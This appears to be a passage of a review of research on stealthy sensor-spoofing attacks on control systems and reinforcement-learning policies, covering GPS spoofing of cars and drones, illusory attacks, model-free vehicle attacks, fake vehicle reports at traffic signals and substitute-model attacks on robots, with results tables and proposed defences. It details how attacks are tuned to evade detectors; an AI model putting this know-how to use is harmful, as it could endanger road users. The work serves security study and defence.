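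Access to the live state estimate did not always help the attacker. After 500 training steps, the black-box attacker, which lacks the estimate, moved the car 8 metres off centre in 96% of runs, while the gray-box attacker, which has it, did so in 50%. By 700 steps both did so in every run. The two attackers also use different kinds of network, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the estimate, but they suggest that hiding it would do little to protect the car.

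In a test in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic physics, the attackers had less access. They could falsify only satellite positions and had no information about the car's speed or heading. They trained on a simple route with 100 readings a second and attacked on other routes with 120. The car left the road and hit objects, and the residual jumped only on impact. Khazraei and colleagues present these runs as examples and give no success rate, so the runs show that the attack can work in new conditions but not how reliably.

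### A drone with a learned policy

In the tests so far, the attacker needed only to move the estimate, because a conventional controller responds predictably to a wrong position. In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) studied a simulated drone navigated by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The network receives the positions of the goal and the nearest obstacle relative to the drone, and the velocities of both the obstacle and the drone. It outputs a target velocity, from which a conventional controller calculates the motor thrust.

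Both relative positions depend on the Kalman filter's position estimate. If the filter places the drone 2 metres east of its true position, the goal and the obstacle each appear 2 metres too far west. The policy may then steer around empty air and into the obstacle.

Panda's attacker falsifies the satellite position and knows the structure of the filter, which open-source flight software can reveal, but has no full model of how the drone flies. Satellite readings arrive less often than motion-sensor readings, so the filter relies on predictions until the next satellite reading. Panda derived limits on the error that can build up this way, then used Bayesian optimisation, a search that chooses each trial using earlier results, to find attacks that did a lot of damage and were hard to detect.

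The attacks cut the rate of successful missions from about 98% to 28–29% and raised the median collision rate from 2% to 70–72%. A detector that scored short stretches of flight distinguished them from normal flight with an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy was close to 1 for a simple attack that swung the position back and forth. A recurrent network that judged whole flights raised an alarm in 10–15% of flights under these attacks, compared with nearly all flights under the simple attack.

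The search requires the outcome of each trial mission, so an attacker would have to practise on the policy or a close imitation of it. Panda proposes that designers use the method to find dangerous cases before deployment, when they have both the policy and the trial outcomes.

### Illusory attacks

A χ² alarm checks one set of residuals at a time. A more patient detector could look at everything the controller has received and done, and ask whether the whole history is plausible. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, defined stealth against that kind of detector. They compare the probabilities of all possible histories of observations and actions with and without an attack, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

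    KL(P‖Q) = sum over all histories x of  P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) is the probability of history x in normal operation, and Q(x) is its probability under attack. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more. It measures how strongly, on average, one normal history counts as evidence against an attack. An ε-illusory attack does as much harm as possible while keeping the divergence at or below ε. In a perfect illusory attack, the divergence is zero, and no detector that works from these histories can do better than guessing.

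#### An example with one decision

In the paper's example, the victim makes one decision. The true state is A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and each state calls for a different action. The expected rewards in the paper fit a payment of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and nothing for a mistake. Without an attack the victim always acts correctly and expects

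    1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

An attacker who ignores detection always reports the wrong state, and the victim earns nothing. But the victim now sees A two-thirds of the time when it should see A one-third of the time. The divergence is

    1/3 × ln( (1/3) / (2/3) ) + 2/3 × ln( (2/3) / (1/3) ) ≈ 0.23

(Franzmeyer and colleagues report about 0.11, but these probabilities do not give that value.) After 20 independent rounds the evidence adds up to about 4.6, or odds of roughly 100 to 1 that an attack is under way.

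The perfect illusory attacker always reports B when the state is A, but reports A only half the time when the state is B. The victim sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and B with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, exactly as it should. It acts correctly only when the state is B and the attacker reports it truthfully, so it expects

    2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6

A perfectly stealthy attack reduces the victim's reward by one sixth less than an attack without that constraint. The attack can go undetected because the environment is random. If the victim always started in the same known state, the attacker could not misreport that state without being detected.

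#### From one decision to a moving robot

In longer tasks, the attacker misreports the starting position and then keeps the deception consistent. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the pole might start with a slight lean to the left. The attacker reports an equal lean to the right, which is just as likely. From then on, the attacker feeds each of the victim's commands into a simulation of the right-leaning pole and reports the result. The real pole falls because the victim is responding to the simulated one.

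This attack resembles the replay attack on the water tanks, except that the readings respond to the victim's commands. The attacker must control every sensor, read the commands live and have an accurate simulator, but doesn't need to know anything about the policy.

The ε-illusory attack takes more work because a second neural network has to be trained against the victim to produce it. Calculating the true divergence over long histories is impractical, so training instead penalises each reported observation for its distance from the one that should have followed the previous report. In practice this penalty is close to a residual, and the training resembles that of Khazraei and colleagues.

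Franzmeyer and colleagues tested both attacks on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their detector learned each system's normal motion, scored every step and added up the scores. Its threshold gave a false alarm in about 3% of normal runs. They compared the attacks with the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues, which limits only the size of the errors. That adversary and the ε-illusory attack both had an ℓ2 limit of 0.2 per step, while the perfect attack had a limit of 1. Each cell gives the victim's average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the detector raised an alarm.

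| Task | No attack | Learned adversary | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

Avoiding detection barely reduced the damage the attacker could do on CartPole, but reduced it considerably on HalfCheetah. The perfect attack on Hopper took away less than a third of the reward. The ε-illusory attack had low alarm rates partly because Franzmeyer and colleagues set its limit to match the detector's sensitivity on each task. A real attacker would need the same detector, or a good guess at it, to set the limit this way.

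They also showed short videos of the pendulum and CartPole to ten graduate students who did not know the purpose of the study. The students marked 34% of the normal clips as suspicious, 32% of the ε-illusory clips and 81% of the clips with the learned adversary. Even with ten people, this is convincing evidence that the learned adversary is easier to notice. The similar rates for normal and ε-illusory clips are weaker evidence that people cannot detect illusory attacks, because the students found a third of the normal clips suspicious and the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames.

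### Attackers who start from recordings

The attackers above need the filter's internal values, a simulator or practice against the victim. The attacker in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks* needs none of these. It has no plant model, filter gains, filter estimates or alarm settings, and learns only from recordings of normal sensor traffic. It must still record a long stretch of this traffic unnoticed, understand what each signal means, read the network live and rewrite at least one signal. The vehicle must also behave during the attack as it did in the recordings.

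The attacker trains a network on the recordings to predict the signal it will falsify. The prediction errors substitute for the true Kalman residuals, with which they had a correlation of 0.97. A second network generates false readings that move the signal as far as possible from its true value while keeping the prediction errors within their normal range.

The main test used a simulated 380-kilogram electric vehicle at about 20 kilometres an hour, with a conventional controller. The attacker falsified only the sideways position. During a lane change, the vehicle strayed up to 2.51 metres, in a lane whose edge is 0.9 metres from its centre, and spent 3.37 seconds outside the lane. The χ² alarm went off in 0.7% of readings, compared with 0.9% without an attack. On a test bench with real network hardware and a simulated truck, a similar attack changed the speed by 7.7 kilometres an hour.

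The paper's figures show the attack evading only two of five learned intrusion detectors, although the paper reports that it evaded all five. Each detector had a false-alarm rate of 1%. The two that watched only the falsified signal flagged 0.1% of attacked readings, while the three that compared several signals flagged 23% to 28%. The vehicle sends a thousand readings a second, so each of those three would flag more than 200 a second during the attack, against about ten normally. An operator who counted alarms over even one second should notice the difference. The attack could falsify the position signal, but it could not keep the vehicle's true motion from showing up in the heading and the rate of turn.

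*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), a follow-up from November 2026, got better results with a simpler method. The attacker fits a linear formula that predicts the vehicle's sideways position from the previous 40 values of the position, the steering command and the rate of turn. The false signal is this prediction plus a small offset that grows gradually. The vehicle strayed by 1.25 metres, half as far as in the October test, but stayed outside the lane for 9.21 seconds. None of the seven monitors, five of them learned detectors, raised an alarm in more than 2.4% of readings, while cruder attacks set off alarms in 66% to 100% of readings.

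For comparison, ud din and Ahmed gave another attacker the plant model, the filter gain and the normal spread of the residuals. The extra knowledge gave no clear advantage in damage or stealth. Because this attack required confidential design data, its ISO/SAE 21434 feasibility rating was "Low", compared with "High" for the attack that needed only recordings.

Recordings can also tell an attacker when to act. In June 2026, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Budgeted Attack Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, limited the attacker to a set share of time steps. At the chosen steps the attacker reflects the reading about its prediction:

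    false reading = 2 × predicted reading − true reading

The attacker flips the sign of the residual, so +0.3 becomes −0.3. The χ² alarm squares the residual, so g does not change, but the filter corrects its estimate in the wrong direction. The attacker does this only when the residual is large, because those readings give the filter the most information. Flipping the sign exactly requires the filter's own prediction, which this attacker does not have, so it uses a network trained on recordings instead.

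In simulation, the alarm rate was the same with and without the attack: 1.08% for bell-curve noise and 0.69% for noise with more extreme values. The noise with more extreme values resembled the residuals in recordings from a real truck. Under that noise, attacking 30% of the steps raised the average squared estimation error to 1.84 times normal. An attacker who knew the plant model but assumed bell-curve noise chose the wrong threshold, attacked too rarely and raised the error to only 1.37 times normal. The damage was modest in both cases because the simulated plant is stable, so the error cannot grow without limit.

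A defender can make it harder for an attacker to learn a system by observing it. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues studied an attacker who must learn how a linear plant behaves before overriding its readings and commands (*Learning-based attacks in cyber-physical systems*, 2018). They derived limits on the attacker's chance of fooling the controller and showed that the controller can reduce that chance by adding a carefully designed signal to its commands.

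### Small errors that show and large errors that hide

Sensor errors can be detected even when they are small, although research on norm budgets often treats small errors as hidden. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this by reducing the ℓ2 limit to 0.05 per step. Their detector still caught the learned adversary in 76% of pendulum runs, 81% of CartPole runs, 87% of Hopper runs and every HalfCheetah run. With the same limit, the ε-illusory attack triggered the detector in at most 1.5% of runs. The rates differed because of how the errors followed one another, which a limit on each step does not control.

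*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found something similar in a simulated power system. A statistical test could detect the false observations when it compared many of them with normal ones. An attacker could pass the test only by using a tighter norm bound, which made the changes smaller and less harmful. Large errors can also go undetected in pendulums and drones, and a car 14 metres from the centre of its lane can report that it is in the middle.

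Norm budgets keep one clear advantage, because a guarantee for every error up to a given size holds whether or not anyone detects the attack. Detection helps only if the system can then do something useful. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the attacker no credit for any run in which the detector raised an alarm. That rule might be reasonable for a parked vehicle, but a drone that detects in mid-flight that its position reading is false still has to land. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend combining policies that tolerate small errors with detectors that catch large ones. In their tests, a defence that averages the policy's decisions over slightly altered inputs improved performance under attack by 61% at an error limit of 0.05 but only 15% at 0.2.

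Stealth claims are also hard to compare, because each one refers to a particular detector.

| Work | What the attack has to satisfy | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Khazraei and colleagues | alarm probability of at most ε at each step | one χ² alarm |
| Khazraei and Pajic | no detector beats a random guess | any |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | KL divergence of at most ε | any that uses the victim's history; one in the tests |
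| ud din and Ahmed | alarm rate of at most 3% on every monitor | seven named monitors |

Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, had already objected that earlier results covered only one type of residual alarm. The difference can be large. Suppose an attack shifts a single sensor's residual by half a standard deviation and leaves its spread unchanged. A χ² alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate now goes off in about 2% of readings, which is within the 3% that ud din and Ahmed allow. But the KL divergence is

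    ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 per reading

which adds up to 5 after 40 independent readings, or odds of about 150 to 1. At a thousand readings a second, a detector that kept a running total and knew what shift to look for could have strong evidence within a twentieth of a second.

*Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) uses the divergence to detect attacks. In its simulations, a constant bias chosen for stealth pushed the residuals over the threshold only briefly, when the attack began, while a randomly chosen bias kept them above it. A system that ignores brief alarms would therefore miss the stealthy attack.

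An attack can also be detectable because it makes g too small. If the attacker sends exactly the reading that the filter predicts, g is zero at every step and the χ² alarm never sounds. This attack is perfectly stealthy under the definition of Khazraei and colleagues, but it would be easy to detect under the KL definition because real sensors always have some noise. The October 2026 attack on the electric vehicle has a mild form of this flaw, since g averaged 2.21 during the attack and 3.01 in normal operation. With three sensors and independent residuals, an average over a thousand readings should vary by only about 0.08, so an alarm with both a lower and an upper threshold on this average would probably have caught the attack.

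## Traffic signals: only the false reports a road user could send

A norm limits how far each false reading can be from the truth, and an alarm limits how unusual the readings can look. At a road junction, the limit can instead come from what the attacker can physically reach. Some traffic signals count vehicles from the radio messages that the vehicles broadcast, so someone with a tampered transmitter can add cars that do not exist, but cannot delete other people's cars or change the count on a street they have no access to. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) builds a threat model on these facts and measures how much more harm an attacker could do by knowing more about the controller.

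### A junction with 16 readings

The controller runs a four-way junction with two controlled lanes on each approach. For each lane, it receives the queue length and how long the first vehicle has waited, for a total of 16 readings. Every 10 seconds, a neural network trained with PPO selects one of eight phases, each a set of movements that can safely have a green light together. Keeping the current phase gives another 10 seconds of green, while changing it means 3 of the 10 seconds are yellow. In training, the controller was rewarded for reducing queues and waiting times.

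The attacker is on one approach, in a vehicle or at the roadside, and sees the four readings from that approach and the phase the controller chooses. Saleh and colleagues assume that the attacker can observe the full phase directly rather than inferring it from a single traffic light. The attacker cannot see the other 12 readings or the policy's parameters, gradients and rewards. They call this attacker black-box, although it has a little inside knowledge, because its imitation of the controller uses the same layout and scale for the readings as the controller itself.

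The allowed changes are

    0 ≤ δ_i ≤ ε   for the two queue lengths on the attacker's approach
    δ_i = 0       for the other 14 readings

The software divides each queue length by 40 vehicles before passing it to the network. An ε of 0.25 therefore means 0.25 × 40 = 10 invented vehicles in each lane, and an ε of 0.5 means 20. Across both lanes, the totals are 20 and 40.

This makes the attack realizable, meaning that someone with the stated access could produce the false readings. The access determines which readings can change and in which direction, but the researchers chose the number of invented vehicles. The length of the street limits that number. At about 6.5 metres per queued vehicle, 20 invented vehicles would take up 130 metres of lane behind the real ones.

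### What extra knowledge was worth

Saleh and colleagues simulated a real junction in Cologne with eight random variations of its traffic. The attacker with a substitute model uses this imitation of the controller to find the false count most likely to change the phase. The table gives the average wait in seconds across all vehicles in the simulation. The results for the two attacks that use the victim's gradients come from a separate set of ten runs.

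| Attacker | What the attacker uses | 10 invented vehicles per lane | 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random inflation | nothing | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Substitute model, one approach | 4 readings and the phase | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Substitute model, all approaches | 16 readings and the phase | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always the maximum | nothing | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Victim's gradients, realizable changes only | the parameters | 17.0 | – |
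| Victim's gradients, any reading up or down | the parameters | 56.4 | – |

Apart from random inflation, every realizable attack with ten invented vehicles per lane led to an average wait of 15 to 18 seconds. The differences between these attacks are about as large as the variation between runs. For example, the one-approach substitute attack averaged 15.4 seconds in the first set of runs and 16.4 in the second. The substitute model predicted the controller's phase 79% of the time when it saw one approach and 99% when it saw all four, but the two attacks did similar harm.

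The rule of always adding the maximum needs no model and, unlike most attacks on learned policies, no live readings.

#### Why the attacker had so little to learn

On a walking robot, the most harmful combination of errors changes from moment to moment, and an attacker can push each of Walker2d's 17 readings to one of its two limits in 2^17, or 131,072, ways. At the junction, the attacker can change only two readings and can only increase them, which leaves four such combinations: add vehicles to neither lane, to the left lane, to the right lane, or to both. A controller trained to shorten queues will tend to give more green time to a longer one, so the attacker can guess the most harmful combination without studying the controller.

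The gradient attacks also end up at the maximum. They make ten adjustments per decision, each worth 15% of the budget, so seven in the same direction are enough to reach it. Saleh and colleagues confirm that their attack mostly fills both lanes to the limit.

Random inflation did less harm, perhaps only because it adds fewer false vehicles. If the number added is drawn uniformly between zero and the limit, it averages half the limit. The results fit this explanation, since random inflation of up to 20 vehicles led to a wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from always adding ten. Random inflation still almost doubled the normal wait, although Saleh and colleagues say that it "fails".

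A more selective attack did worse. It used the substitute model to act only at the 4% of decisions it classed as critical, and the average wait stayed at 5.2 seconds.

#### Who waits

With ten invented vehicles per lane, the attacker's approach received green 66% of the time, up from 46%. The invented queue never clears, so the controller keeps giving it green. The average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, but the wait on the attacker's approach fell only from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. The overall average is higher than either figure because it also includes vehicles outside the eight controlled lanes. The controller changed phase less often than before, so time lost to yellow lights does not explain the longer waits.

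A driver would gain only half a second from the attack, so sabotage is a more plausible motive than saving time. *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller* (2022) considers an attacker who profits from congestion on a particular road.

### How far the result carries

The comparison of knowledge levels comes from one junction and one trained controller, which was unusually vulnerable. Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers in the same way and attacked them with the one-approach substitute model. Ten invented vehicles per lane raised their average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with individual results between 10.0 and 13.3. At the main controller, the attack added about 10 seconds, bringing the wait to 15.4. The paper's limitations section states that all results come from a single controller, which contradicts this test. The test shows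 that the weakness is not limited to one controller, but it did not include the other attackers, so it cannot show whether knowledge matters as little against the other five.

The attack still worked when the amount of traffic changed. Ten invented vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds with 20% less traffic, and from 8.3 to 17.4 seconds with 20% more.

The attacker with the victim's gradients is also weaker than a full-knowledge attacker could be, because it considers one decision at a time and tries to change the phase regardless of the resulting delay. In the robot experiments, attackers that practised on the victim and planned ahead did much more damage than attackers that simply tried to change the command. A similar attacker might learn when invented vehicles cause the most delay. The 17.0 seconds in the table comes from one method, and the most harmful realizable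 attack could be worse.

Dropping realizability raised the wait to 56.4 seconds, but it removed three restrictions at once. The attacker could change readings on every approach, lower them as well as raise them, and falsify waiting times as well as queues. With ε = 0.25, that attacker could hide ten queued vehicles on one street and add 50 seconds to the reported wait on another. The comparison does not show which of these changes caused the longer wait. Falsifying waiting times may be realistic, since Saleh and colleagues consider a false waiting time on the attacker's own approach at least as easy to send as a false queue, and left it out to be cautious. A real roadside attacker might therefore cause waits longer than 17 seconds.

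Knowledge would probably help an attacker more if the channel were less restricted. An attacker who could add or remove vehicles on any of the four approaches would have to work out which street to favour, which would depend on the traffic at the time.

The harm also depends on the alternative to the learned controller. A fixed timetable for the Cologne junction produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds, longer than under any of the realizable attacks. An operator who suspected an attack and switched to that timetable would make the delays worse. However, the timetable's wait was seven times as long as the learned controller's, which may mean that the timetable suited the junction poorly.

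Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, found the opposite in some conditions. They simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, and compared learned controllers that estimate the value of each phase with a timetable from a standard formula. Their attacker added a random number of vehicles, between about one and five on average, to the counts for a randomly chosen phase. Outside peak hours, the learned controllers did better than the timetable when there was no attack, but worse under the stronger attacks. So the vulnerability is not limited to Cologne or to PPO. Stern and Kiani also warn that few vehicles yet have the necessary radios, so such results depend on assumptions about how people will adopt them.

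### Earlier attacks with more vehicles or more knowledge

*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) provides the best independent evidence that the attacker can guess the right direction. In its simulation of Monaco, learned controllers ran 30 junctions, and 30 of the 493 vehicles colluded to shorten their own journeys. Each colluding vehicle could claim to be up to ten vehicles. The colluding vehicles did not know the controllers' policies, but they could learn by trial and error and coordinate their reports.

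| Colluders' reports | Colluders' average wait (s) | Other vehicles' average wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| Random | 3.1 | 34.7 |
| Always ten | 1.95 | 37.6 |
| Learned | 1.15 | 40.9 |

Colluders who always claimed to be ten vehicles saved 94% as much time as those using the learned strategy, a difference of 0.8 seconds. Learning helped a little because colluders sometimes arrive at the same junction from different directions, and their exaggerated claims then compete. Training took about 3,000 simulated episodes, and Qu and colleagues estimate that even 1,000 could take a year or more on real roads, so few drivers would go to that trouble for such a small gain.

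Two studies of I-SIG, a traffic signal controller that is not learned, suggest that knowledge matters more when the attacker has more choices. I-SIG, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, estimates each vehicle's arrival time from its reported position and speed, then calculates the signal timings expected to cause the least delay. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) gives the attacker a single vehicle, knowledge of the algorithm and access to every message the controller receives. The attacker can make the false vehicle appear in any of eight traffic movements with any of 131 arrival times, giving 1,048 options at each decision.

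The most harmful choice was usually a vehicle due to arrive very late. I-SIG planned only two stages ahead, because the roadside computer could not handle more in time, so each movement got only one green in the plan. To serve the late vehicle, the system held the light green and kept everyone else waiting. This raised the total delay by as much as 68.1%. Without an attack, I-SIG cuts delay by 26.6%, so the attacked system would leave drivers with

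    (1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) ≈ 1.23

times the delay they would have without I-SIG. In a simulation of a real junction, during the resulting jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, attacked the same system without knowing its algorithm. They trained a substitute model on the messages that vehicles and signals broadcast. One false vehicle per decision raised total delay by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%. The attacker's weaker knowledge may explain part of the difference from the earlier study's 68.1%, but the tests also differed. The earlier study tried every option on each traffic snapshot and kept the worst. Huang and colleagues ran five hours of continuous traffic and looked for the largest change in the signal timings, which does not necessarily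 cause the longest delay.

They also explain that false reports can change how long a light stays green and the order in which the lights change, but that separate safety hardware prevents conflicting movements from getting green at the same time. The immediate result is congestion, not a collision caused by two green lights.

*Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq, 2020) considers a more patient attacker, who watches several junctions for long periods before sending reports from invented vehicles. To avoid alarms, the attacker spreads these vehicles over several junctions and never puts more in a lane than the lane could carry. The attacker's budget is therefore based on a physical limit, unlike the choice of ten or 20 vehicles in the Cologne study.

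### A valid signature on a false report

The US system for connected vehicles requires each message to carry a digital signature, backed by a certificate issued in advance. The signature verifies the sender but not the reported position and speed, which come from the vehicle's own equipment. The owner has unlimited physical access to that equipment and can falsify the data before the radio signs the message, so the signature is still valid. Huang and colleagues compare this to faking a phone's location to play Pokémon Go.

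Authentication can still limit how many vehicles one sender can claim to be. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated vehicle can pose as ten. Their attacker needs either several identities or control of a device that reports the count for the whole approach. If the system counts certificates, a driver with one genuine certificate could add only one vehicle, which corresponds to an ε of 1/40, or 0.025, a quarter of the smallest budget in the study. Whether an attacker could realistically invent ten vehicles therefore depends on how the junction counts traffic.

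In some designs, one sender can fake several vehicles. When fewer than 95% of vehicles have radios, I-SIG estimates how many vehicles without radios are in the queue. It measures the distance to the farthest stopped vehicle with a radio and allows 6.56 metres per vehicle. A car can therefore create a false queue of ten in an empty lane by sending one correctly signed message that claims it is stopped 66 metres back. Another design lets vehicles report other vehicles their sensors detect. Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, found that one fake vehicle with invented detections raised the average delay at a learned controller by 62.5%.

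A signature cannot show whether a report is true, so Saleh and colleagues propose checking whether it is plausible, by comparing the approaches with one another and applying physical limits to how fast a queue can grow. If vehicles in a lane arrive at least two seconds apart, no more than five can join a queue in 10 seconds, so a sudden jump of ten must be false. An attacker could get past this check by adding five vehicles and then five more, as in the slow drift of the car-following example. Invented vehicles never cross the stop line, so a roadside sensor that counts departures could help expose them.

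Shen, Wan and colleagues tested a more elaborate check for I-SIG in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. Roadside cameras can see about 100 metres, but vehicle radios reach about 300, so an attacker can claim a position that no camera can check. The detector starts from the vehicles the cameras can see and predicts where the more distant ones should be, using a model of how cars follow one another. It picks the five vehicles whose reports fit the predictions worst, then recalculates the signal timings with each of them removed, one at a time. If removing a vehicle reduces the expected delay enough, the detector flags that vehicle's report as false.

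In simulation, the detector caught at least 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7%. When every vehicle had a radio, it caught all attacks with no false alarms. When only half had one, a threshold high enough to prevent all false alarms reduced the detection rate to 0.5%. I-SIG made between about 70 and 140 decisions in each simulation of just over an hour, so a 7% rate would mean roughly five to ten false alarms per simulation. Shen and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms by combining evidence from several decisions. Even after an attack is detected, the controller lacks a reliable count. *MDRC* (2026) addresses this by reconstructing the traffic state after an alarm.

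The attacks in that test came from the 2018 study and were not designed to evade the detector. Plausibility checks could also make an attacker's knowledge valuable again, because the attacker would need to know how many invented vehicles the checks allow and how quickly those vehicles can appear. Saleh and colleagues recommend testing any such defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

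## Robots attacked through a substitute model

At the Cologne junction, a substitute model that imitated the controller helped the attacker little more than guessing did. Such a model can help much more on a robot, where the most harmful errors are harder to guess. An attacker who lacks the victim's parameters can build or download a substitute and use its gradients in place of the victim's. An attack transfers when changes computed on one model also work on another.

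Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used a substitute model to attack classifiers in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They sent inputs to the target, recorded the labels it returned, and trained the substitute on the pairs. Behzadan and Munir showed in 2017 that altered inputs also transfer between reinforcement learning agents, and Behzadan and Hsu (2019) built substitutes by imitating a policy's behaviour. Fan and colleagues point out that attacks of this type still query the victim to train the substitute, whereas their own attack does not.

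### Why the changes transfer

Take the earlier example of a command equal to 0.8 times one reading minus 0.5 times another, which errors of up to 0.05 in each reading can shift by at most 0.065. Suppose the attacker's substitute has the wrong numbers:

    victim:      command = 0.8x − 0.5y
    substitute:  command = 0.6x − 0.7y

On the substitute, the most effective change raises x by 0.05 and lowers y by 0.05. The same change moves the victim's command by the full 0.065. The substitute's errors do not weaken this attack, because under an ℓ∞ limit the most effective change depends only on the signs of the coefficients. If the substitute had a plus sign in front of y, the attacker would raise both readings and move the victim's command by only 0.015.

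With many equally influential readings, and a share p of the signs correct, the attacker achieves this fraction of the largest possible shift:

    2p − 1

A substitute that gets three-quarters of the signs right therefore produces half the maximum effect. Random signs cancel out on average, and with 100 readings they typically produce about a tenth of the maximum. So an attack using even a mediocre substitute can do far more damage than noise of the same size.

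In a neural network the signs vary with the state, so the two models have to agree on them near the current readings. They may agree because the task requires it, since any competent driving policy slows down when the gap ahead shrinks. They may also agree because one model is a modified copy of the other, which is common among large robot models.

### An attack built from 20 safe recordings

In the study by Fan and colleagues, the attacker has 20 recorded episodes of a controller behaving safely, including the sensor readings, the commands and the readings that followed. The attacker also has an environment that matches the task and gives its reward, and can read and alter the live sensor readings. The attacker prepares without using the victim and does not know which safety rule the victim must obey.

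The attacker infers that rule through inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which compares the recordings with the behaviour of a learner that pursues the same reward without knowing the rule. Suppose a car earns reward for driving fast, but the recorded car never exceeds 10 kilometres an hour. The learner will soon drive faster, so readings that are common for the learner and absent from the recordings are likely to break a rule. A small network learns to output −1 for readings from the recordings and +1 for readings from the learner. The learner then trains with a penalty for readings that score above zero, and the process repeats. Two rounds were enough here, each with 20 episodes of practice.

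A second network, the learned dynamics, predicts the next readings from the current ones and a command. The attacker fits it to the recordings alone. The substitute policy is the learner itself, frozen after the last round. At each step of the attack, the three models work as a chain:

    choose δ_t to maximise  ĉ( f( o_t, π_sub(o_t + δ_t) ) ),  with no entry of δ_t larger than ε

π_sub is the substitute policy, f the learned dynamics and ĉ the inferred constraint. Suppose the car is travelling at 9.5 kilometres an hour. The attacker tries a false speed of 8.5, the substitute accelerates, the dynamics model predicts a true speed of 10.4, and ĉ is high for that speed. The dynamics model receives the true readings because the car moves from its true state. The attacker improves δ_t in 25 small steps, using gradients through ĉ, f and π_sub, before sending the false reading to the victim. If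 the victim also accelerates, the car breaks the limit.

The constraint score measures how much a reading differs from the recordings, not how dangerous it is. To check that the constraint was useful, Fan and colleagues retrained it with shuffled labels. The properly trained constraint produced 1.4 to 4.6 times as many violations as the one trained on shuffled labels.

#### Five simulated tasks

In four tasks, run in the Bullet-Safety-Gym simulator, a car or drone moves in a circle or along a corridor. The fifth task is driving on a road in the MetaDrive simulator. The safety cost is the number of steps on which the vehicle breaks a rule, out of at most 300 in the Bullet tasks and 1,001 in MetaDrive. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

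| Task | Violation | Budgets (ε) | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | crossing a side boundary | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 124.8 |
| DroneCircle | crossing a side boundary | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.2 | 27.2 | 54.8 |
| CarRun | leaving the corridor or speeding | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 256.6 |
| DroneRun | leaving the corridor or speeding | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 256.1 |
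| MetaDrive | exceeding 10 km/h | 0.003, 0.005, 0.007 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 11.9 |

These budgets apply to the raw readings, unlike those for the walking robots, so the numbers for the two sets of tasks are not comparable.

In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget, the attack caused more violations than any of the random attacks, which were the only other attacks with the same access. In 7 of those 12, including all three on MetaDrive, it also caused more violations than two attacks that use the victim's own estimates of future reward and cost.

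The count of 12 out of 15 covers only five policies, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Fan and colleagues used smaller budgets for DroneCircle than for the other three Bullet tasks, to stay within the range where the total cost rises. With larger errors, most flights end early, so the total falls even though violations per step keep increasing.

A further test on the Bullet tasks used 11 pairs of independently trained policies, again with three budgets each. The method beat random noise in only 19 of 33 cases when the attacker had recordings of the policy under attack, and in 25 of 33 when the recordings came from a different safe policy for the same task. The attacker therefore does not need recordings of the policy under attack, so an operator gains little by keeping a robot's logs secret if someone else has published recordings of the same task.

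On CarRun, the attacker sometimes failed to infer the rule from the victim's recordings but succeeded with another policy's recordings. In one case, switching recordings raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4. Violations are so rare in this task that some recordings apparently contain little information about the rule.

#### What the substitute costs the attacker

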